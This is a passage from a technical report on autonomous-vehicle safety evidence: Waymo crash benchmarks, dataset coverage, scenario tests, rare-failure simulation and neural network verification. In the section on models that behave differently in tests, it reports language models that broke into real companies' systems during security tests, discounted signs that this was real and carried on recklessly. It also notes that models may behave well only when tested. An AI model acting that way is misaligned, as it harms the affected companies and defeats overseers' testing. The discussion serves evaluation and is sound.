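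The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and seven involving pedestrians, against an expected 93. For rear-end crashes the reduction was only 48%, with 88 against an expected 169. An automated car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, usually only one of them a Waymo, so dividing the number of human crashes by the miles humans drive would make Waymo look almost twice as bad by comparison. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.

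Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that are not reported to the police. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks are not adjusted for unreported crashes. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, so these benchmarks may understate Waymo's advantage.

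Waymo's researchers published this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). An earlier paper, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The estimate has therefore hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities.

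Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human drivers in recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The trade association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

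### Independent analyses and other operators

Waymo or its partners produced most of this evidence, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The main independent evaluation so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They then compared the crashes that met this standard with police records of human driving.

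They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Some results were inconclusive. For example, the cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% fewer to almost four times as many.

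The two sets of results differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate only 35% below the human one there, and an injury-crash rate 76% below it. Waymo reports an injury-crash rate 90% below the human one. Much of the gap comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo estimates that humans would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, while IIHS estimates 1.27. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of that difference. In San Francisco the rest of the difference probably reflects geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts that its cars serve and IIHS covers a wider urban area. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about half the human one. In both analyses Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but a figure such as 90% depends heavily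 on which human drivers they are compared with.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury figures because there are no passengers to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Jang compared the more severe crashes from all operators and found injuries in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes, but it doesn't show how well they protect passengers in a crash.

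Other American operators must report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Amazon's Zoox and 10 for everyone else, including crashes with a safety driver on board. Without the distances, those counts can't show whether the cars are safe. Waymo's results don't transfer to its competitors either. An early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), put Cruise's driverless crash rate above Waymo's, although each company had driven at most about a million miles.

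Tesla had covered about 380,000 driverless miles by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item that drew on the American site Electrek. At the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, average drivers would be expected to have between one and two injury crashes over that distance. About a quarter of the time they would have none, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

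### Which claims the miles support

The mileage now supports the claim that, on surface streets in the places where it operates, Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury and airbag crashes than average human drivers. Jang's comparison of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, is consistent with this. Crashes caused by turning across another vehicle's path and crashes involving no other vehicle each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

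The claim about serious injuries is almost as strong, despite the small count. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating. Because Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, this crash could raise its total from three to five. The overall reduction would still be about 90%, but in Phoenix alone it could fall from 90% to roughly 70%. Waymo also marks a case as "unknown" when it can't obtain the police report in time, and with so few serious crashes, a few unresolved cases would matter.

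Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure requires a record without deaths. Waymo's record doesn't meet that condition, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. The IIHS figures suggest that human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance on city streets. Waymo's record would be significantly better than that at 95% confidence with one fatal crash, but would fall just short with two. This comparison is a poor basis for policy because a single crash, perhaps one that another driver caused, can change the conclusion.

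The comparison covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo excludes its limited freeway mileage, its main cities get little or no snow, and its cars use roads it has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, which may mean that its cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Neither Waymo nor IIHS could correct for this, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour of the day.

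The mileage also cannot show that Waymo meets the UN's "competent and careful" standard, because both analyses compare Waymo with drivers of every kind. Waymo uses separate tests to compare its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver.

The hardest problem is that the software changes, sometimes through a formal recall, while the miles accumulate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as support for a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. Waymo pools data from all its versions, arguing that researchers routinely do this when they study features such as automatic emergency braking, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's record so far, but less so for judging the next version.

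Zhao and colleagues calculated how much driving a new version needs after an old one has met the human benchmark. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough under their method. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, which takes about five weeks at Waymo's pace. If they are only 80% sure, it needs 170 million miles, or about ten months, by which time the company will probably have replaced it. The same arithmetic applies when a developer takes an unchanged car to a new city. Most of the assurance about a new version therefore has to come from checks before release, including simulation, rather than from the miles that earlier versions drove.

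## Data coverage, scenario tests and simulation

Engineers can begin checking a learned component before training it. Because the training examples take the place of a specification, engineers can write requirements for the examples and measure whether the data meet them.

### What the data must contain

Dataset requirements start from the operational design domain (ODD). If a car is meant to drive at night, its dataset needs night driving, and someone has to decide how much, with which road users and at what distances. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, lists nine properties a dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) turn such properties into requirements that a script can check. One example requires at least 10,000 images,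 all labelled, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. Passing this check shows little about coverage by itself, since 10,000 labelled images from one sunny afternoon would pass.

Labels also need to be checked. If annotators skip pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked cars, the network learns to treat them as background, and a test set with the same omissions will score the network's misses as correct. Large developers use other models to draw many of the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues note that these models' errors are unpredictable, which makes reviewers slow to find them. Developers therefore also run automatic checks and send doubtful frames to people.

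Test data also have to be separate from training data. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a developer who splits one recording between the two sets is partly testing the network's memory. Recording the same streets for both sets causes a similar problem. Researchers found this overlap in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets. When the researchers split the data by location instead, the measured performance of networks that build road maps dropped significantly.

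Finally, developers need provenance records of where and when each recording was made, which sensors and settings were used, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the network used it. If they discover that a camera was misaligned for a month, they can use these records to find which frames to remove and which networks to retrain.

### Finding and closing a coverage gap

To measure coverage, engineers divide each condition in the ODD into bins, such as ten-metre steps of distance, and count the examples in each. They then compare the counts with the proportions they want. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to neural networks that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. The dataset for each network had 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters. For the difference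 in altitude between the two aircraft, the data spanned 93% of the required range and filled 90% of the bins. But most of the encounters were within 500 feet, while the target distribution spread them out to 2,800 feet.

One measure of such a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P / Q)

where P is a bin's target share and Q its share of the actual data. A perfect match gives 0. Stefani and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a failure, and the altitude data scored 1.04.

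These thresholds can be too lenient for the conditions that matter most. Suppose a fifth of a car's driving will be at night, but only a twentieth of its data is:

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.95) = 0.14

Stefani and colleagues rate anything from 0.05 to 0.15 as "good", so this dataset would be rated good even though it has only a quarter of the night driving it needs. They accept that conditions important to safety need tighter limits.

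A failed check may also mean that the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues assumed a bell curve for altitude but concede that real encounters probably cluster at small differences. The result also depends on the measure used. The same altitude data scored as good on a second measure that is less sensitive to empty bins. The chi-squared test, which European aviation guidance suggests, rejected even a nearly perfect match, because with almost two million rows even tiny deviations are statistically significant.

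Checking conditions one at a time will not reveal missing combinations. Ten conditions with five values each form almost 10 million combinations, far too many to collect, but only 1,125 pairs of values, so developers following the aviation guidance are expected to cover the pairs. Checking pairs would reveal that the data has no examples of rain at dusk, but it might not reveal a lack of overturned lorries in rain at dusk.

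Suppose a check of a car's data finds hardly any pedestrians on rainy nights. Engineers can search the fleet's recordings for more, send cars out in the rain, and stage or simulate what they still lack. They label the new examples and set some aside for testing before they retrain. Then they rerun all the earlier tests, because retraining can make the network worse elsewhere. They also have to measure coverage again, since a week of driving on rainy nights adds many empty wet streets as well as pedestrians. Stefani and colleagues describe a loop of this kind but did not run it.

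Abbaspour and colleagues suggest using simulated examples for cases where a network mistakes shadows for obstacles. But if the same simulator supplies both the new training images and the new test images, a better score may only mean that the network has learned what the simulator's shadows look like.

### Scenario tests

Scenario tests examine what the whole car does, unlike data checks, which examine what a network learned from. A scenario describes a road, the weather, the other road users and how they move over a short period.

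Developers collect scenarios from crash records, expert-written lists, and recordings of their own fleets. Crash records show which situations kill people, but they mostly reflect human mistakes. Experts can add situations that have never happened, but only ones they think of. Fleet recordings include situations nobody expected, but most of the recorded driving is uneventful. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate model to search its driverless miles for poor driving, and feeds those moments into its simulator.

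Engineers can estimate how much a scenario catalogue is missing, but they can't show that it is complete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures from earlier research: the share of the operational design domain that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of recorded driving that fits some category in the catalogue. If 3% of a fleet's driving fits no category, engineers should examine it.

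The next step is to turn each scenario, such as a cut-in, into many tests. The EU's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles, as published on EUR-Lex, require track tests of cut-ins that vary the distance, the relative speed, how sharply the other vehicle moves across, and whether it is speeding up or slowing down. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. Testing every combination of 20 values each for the gap, the speed difference, the sideways speed and the road's grip would take 160,000 tests, which is too many for a track but manageable in simulation.

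Each test needs a pass mark. For a cut-in, testers can use the reference driver from UN Regulation 157, who starts braking after 1.15 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle cuts in at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by 5.6 metres a second, so the reference driver loses 6.4 metres before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 2.2 metres to remove the speed difference:

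6.4 + 2.2 = 8.6 metres

The car under test must avoid a crash when the gap is 10 metres. A crash at 7 metres isn't counted as a failure, though testers may still require the car to brake as hard as it can. Engineers run more tests near the boundary between these two cases because most of the useful ones are there.

Testers then run a sample of the tests on a track, with real sensors, tyres and brakes, and dummies in place of people. The EU list includes a "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian. A company that knows every test in advance can tune its car to pass them, so it helps if the assessor chooses some. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarizes a European Commission proposal under which assessors would choose scenarios based on the car's ODD and the manufacturer's safety claims.

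Road tests come last, usually with a safety driver. They are a poor way to measure rare crashes but a good way to find situations missing from the scenario catalogue. Engineers add those situations and repeat the process.

### Simulating rare failures

Scenario tests show whether a car can handle a particular situation. To estimate how often it will crash, engineers also need to know how common each situation is. The simplest approach, plain Monte Carlo sampling, is to run many simulations with conditions drawn at random in their real-world proportions and count the crashes.

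If a crash has probability p in each run, n runs produce about n × p crashes. By chance alone, that count varies by roughly its square root, so

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If the probability of a crash is one in a million per run, that takes about 100 million runs.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) report in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* that their simulator took about 47 seconds per run on a rented machine that cost $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford that once, but not easily for thousands of scenarios every time the software changes.

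Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correct for this by giving each crash less weight. Let f(x) be the real probability of conditions x, and g(x) their probability in the simulation. Then

estimated crash probability = (1/n) × sum of f(x) / g(x) over the runs that crashed

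For example, suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and low sun blinds the camera at the same moment. Each happens in one run out of 1,000, independently, so the true crash probability is one in a million. Engineers raise both probabilities to one half. A quarter of the runs now end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

(1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)² = 1/250,000

The estimate is a quarter of that, or one in a million, which is correct. Getting within 10% takes only about 300 runs, instead of 100 million.

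The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause crashes. Suppose the software also has a fault, unrelated to sun or braking, that causes a crash in one run out of 100,000. The true risk is now 11 in a million. The 300 runs would almost certainly miss the fault, so the estimate would still be about one in a million, with a calculated error of about 10%.

Nobody knows in advance which conditions to make more common when testing in complex traffic, so researchers have tried using software to learn them. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to cause trouble for the car under test. They used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. This method works badly when crashes are rare, because nearly all the training data is uneventful driving. Feng's team removed the uneventful moments and joined up the critical ones, which they called dense reinforcement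 learning. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and the trained drivers made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later built on the idea of dense reinforcement learning.

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the truck developer Torc, tested whether learned searches also work on commercial software. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of a truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain random runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that its crash rate is below about 1 in 670. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40% of its runs, which suggests that methods tested only on such models may not work on commercial software.

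Warner and colleagues searched for crashes in two ways. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning, produced crashes in 95% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses the kind of model behind image generators, produced nine crashes in 300 runs, but these were more varied and came from much more probable position errors. In five of the nine, the truck could still have stopped in time, so the researchers blamed the planning software. Grouping the crashes from adaptive stress testing showed that errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Engineers can use this to decide which measurement to improve.

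The search was looking for crashes, so the 95% is not a crash rate. Turning such results into a rate requires the weights f(x) / g(x), and therefore the real probability of every condition. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic test programmes rarely have this information, and proposes learning it from data. Warner and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming the largest position errors that the truck's sensor requirements would allow. For now, these searches are much better at finding faults than at showing that a car meets a numerical target.

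### Learned world models

Newer simulators may themselves be learned from data. A world model is a neural network that takes a camera image and a planned path and generates video of what the camera would see next. It can produce realistic scenes without anyone building them by hand, but the recordings it learns from contain almost no crashes.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested world models on 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. Each model was given the image from half a second before the impact and the car's actual path. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. Often the car in the generated video slowed down despite the path it had been given, or the vehicle ahead kept a constant distance. In one case, a van in the car's way vanished.

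The researchers then trained a model on about 6,200 crash clips as well as ordinary driving, and it generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for the older models. That false-collision rate may be acceptable when the model is used to decide whether a car should brake. In six trials with a pedestrian dummy, the new model always favoured braking once the dummy had started to cross, while Vista did so 30% of the time. But the new model would be useless for estimating a crash rate of one in a million, because it would generate 80,000 false collisions for every real one.

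### Testing the simulator

All of these methods measure how often a car crashes in the simulator. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides faults, while one that is harder makes engineers waste time fixing faults that don't exist. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these outcomes false confidence and false alarms, and cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driving software.

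Simulated sensors can make test results misleading. A simulated camera may lack dirt, glare and motion blur, so a network finds pedestrians more easily than it would on a real street. A network trained on real images can also fail to recognize a crudely drawn cyclist. Artificial rain on a test track may likewise differ from real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers must compare artificial rain with real weather, even when it is controllable and repeatable.

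Simulated road users can be just as misleading. The easiest way to fill a street with realistic traffic is to replay a recording, but recorded drivers can't react. If the car under test brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it, causing a false alarm. Programmed drivers do react, but if they always give way, the simulation will contain too few crashes.

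The basic check on a simulator is to run the same manoeuvres in it and on a track, then compare the results. Under the EU's 2022 rules, manufacturers can compare how often the sensors detect an object, how positions and speeds change over time, and when the brakes come on. They must also find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate the remaining uncertainty, and allow a safety margin for it. The approval authority may run its own physical tests. Detailed UN guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest it could be adopted.

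Close agreement on average can hide important differences. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compared real traffic with tests that mixed physical and virtual vehicles. The overall movement was similar, but the mixed tests had larger swings. *VP-AutoTest* considered the differences acceptable, though that depends on the test. Larger swings in speed might not affect a lane-keeping test but could change the result of one where cars follow each other closely.

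For safety, the most important check on a simulator is whether the car fails the same tests in simulation as on the track. Few studies check this. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or crashes. More realistic images alone are not evidence that a simulator's test results are more accurate. Engineers most need simulators for crashes, but they have far less real data on crashes than on ordinary driving, so they know least about the simulator's accuracy there.

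### Models that behave differently in tests

General-purpose AI models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. A large language model has learned from text that describes tests, and details of a task can suggest that it is being tested, whereas a network trained only to find pedestrians responds to an image the same way in a test as on the road. Some developers now build driving software on general-purpose models, and military planning tools could use them too.

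A model may behave well in tests and worse in use, but it may also mistake real use for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A model that assists a headquarters in both exercises and real alerts could make the same mistake, with much worse results.

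Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested by running each case twice, once with signs that it is a test and once without. This only works for signs the testers have thought of. A stronger check is to feed the model live data while it controls nothing and record what it would have done. This is practical for a car, which meets real traffic every day, but a nuclear warning centre has no live data from real attacks.

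## Mathematical proofs and run-time monitors

Every test, simulated or live, checks one case at a time. For some neural networks, engineers can instead prove a statement about infinitely many inputs. When they can't, they can run a much simpler program alongside the network, prove properties of that program, and have it override the network's commands when they look dangerous.

### Proving a property of a network

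To set up a proof, an engineer chooses a region of inputs X and a set of safe outputs S. The statement to prove about a network f is then

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in S

For a network that controls a car's speed, the input set X might contain every case with an obstacle less than 10 metres ahead, and the output set S every command that doesn't accelerate. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that software tools called verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside S. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved that every input in X produces an output in S. If it finds one, engineers can study that specific failure. Often the tool runs out of time before it does either.

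A verifier calculates limits on what the network could output, because it can't try every input one by one. The simplest way is to carry a lower and an upper limit, called interval bounds, through the network layer by layer.

Take a toy network that slows a car when it drifts from the centre of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The network has two neurons, and both use the ReLU, a very common operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

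a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

The output y is how much the car slows down, in metres per second. Suppose it must never exceed 1.5.

Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these limits puts y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5. But the network does meet the requirement, because its output is the size of the drift, which is never more than 1. The bounds are loose because they allow a and b to both equal 1, which would mean the car was a metre to the left and a metre to the right of the centre at the same time.

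Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, b is exactly 0, and if x is zero or less, a is exactly 0. In both cases y is at most 1. The cases cover the whole region, so the proof is complete.

Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers first compute tighter bounds. They can do this by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1 without any splitting. Real networks usually need both tighter bounds and splitting.

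Loose bounds get much worse in deeper networks. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead of straight-line bounds in parts of some test networks. The final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. They were still correct, but bounds that wide are unlikely to prove anything useful.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early success, verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft computers. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace the table that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores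 five options: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, delays splitting. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, lets some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, and then repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

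| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved on all | 11 hours |
| Scores "clear of conflict" below a set threshold (low scores are good) when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved on 41, ran out of time on 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Never rates "clear of conflict" the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
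| Advises "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and coming from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The 35 counterexamples resulted from a fault in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Earlier simulations had shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

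These proofs cover only the advice, not whether following it prevents a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its answers were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

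To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues built networks that encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and the player must set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one true condition. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause with conditions p, q and r:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

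This equals 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds these values for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether any network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Verifiers will probably always be too slow for some networks, though these may not be the ones engineers want to use.

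### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 round had eight teams and 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). By July 2026, the competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner solved many of them in about two seconds each.

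The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

| Problem set | Network size (parameters) | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
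| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner solved all 18 of its problems, each of which concerned small changes to the pixels of one photograph. The traffic sign networks are about a hundredth of the size, but most of their weights can take only two values, and their problems allowed larger changes to the image. The 36 counterexamples are altered images of road signs that the networks misclassified. Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many newer vision systems, remain difficult to verify even when they are tiny.

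*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) probably covers the largest networks for which anyone has calculated straight-line bounds. The tool it presents works out in advance everything that depends only on a network's layout, then reuses the results for each new region of inputs. It handled a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, while the tools it was compared with handled at most 968,000. Bounds alone may be too loose to prove a property, but in a separate test that involved repeated splitting, the tool proved 68 properties for which a leading alternative ran out of time.

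Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer problems, the tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that set had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the competition couldn't show whether the extra proofs were right. In the long run the organisers want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for the same.

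### Controllers and perception

Proofs work well for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead and less than a kilometre away" as a few inequalities. The statement "this image contains a pedestrian" has no exact definition in terms of camera pixels, so there is no region X to prove anything about.

Researchers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one image that a person has labelled, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. The proof covers faint noise and some deliberate tampering, but not the same pedestrian seen from another angle, because even a small step to the side changes many pixels by a lot. One problem set in the 2026 competition allows for camera movement, and the winner proved 93 of its 100 properties. But the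 movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's problem sets, the generator produces an image of a road with a vehicle ahead, based on the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The verifier checks every image the generator can produce within a given range. The winner solved 20 of 21 such problems. These proofs apply to real streets only if the generator depicts them accurately, so they have the same weakness as tests in a simulator.

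Making an image network easier to verify also makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. One labelled 57% of the photographs correctly, and the winning verifier could prove that 35% would keep their correct label if each pixel changed by up to 8 shades out of 255. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. A carmaker using a network trained for easier verification would give up a lot of everyday accuracy for protection against small disturbances.

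Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs about all inputs are feasible only if some compact rule describes those inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁴⁷ different texts that are only ten fragments long. It is therefore far from feasible to prove that a planning assistant never recommends an attack, whatever reports it reads.

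For controllers, engineers can include the motion of the vehicle in the proof, which they did not do for ACAS Xu. In the drone problems, verifiers checked whether a controller would bring a drone back to steady flight from anywhere in a given region. In another set, covering nine control tasks, they checked whether a system that starts in a safe state always stays in one. The winner settled all 12 problems in that set, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. These systems have only two to six variables, and each proof depends on the accuracy of its equations of motion. The drone problems, for example, used a small network trained to approximate those equations.

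### AI-written proofs for ordinary code

Most of the software in a car or an aircraft has no learned components, and engineers can prove properties of it with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks every step of a proof. The main obstacle has been labour. The 2009 correctness proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years.

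AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs in advanced mathematics, and the same skill should make proofs about code much easier to produce. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof assistant rejects any faulty step. People still have to read the requirement, since an AI could prove one that is too weak to matter. So far the public evidence comes mostly from mathematics and research software, and makers of cars and aircraft have published little about using such proofs in their products. Vibecheck shows a related benefit, with no recorded errors on the main problems in 2026, but its developers established this by testing it, not by proving it correct.

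Easier proofs of ordinary code could make it practical to verify the simple programs that monitor a learned component, but they won't produce a definition of a pedestrian.

### How a run-time monitor works

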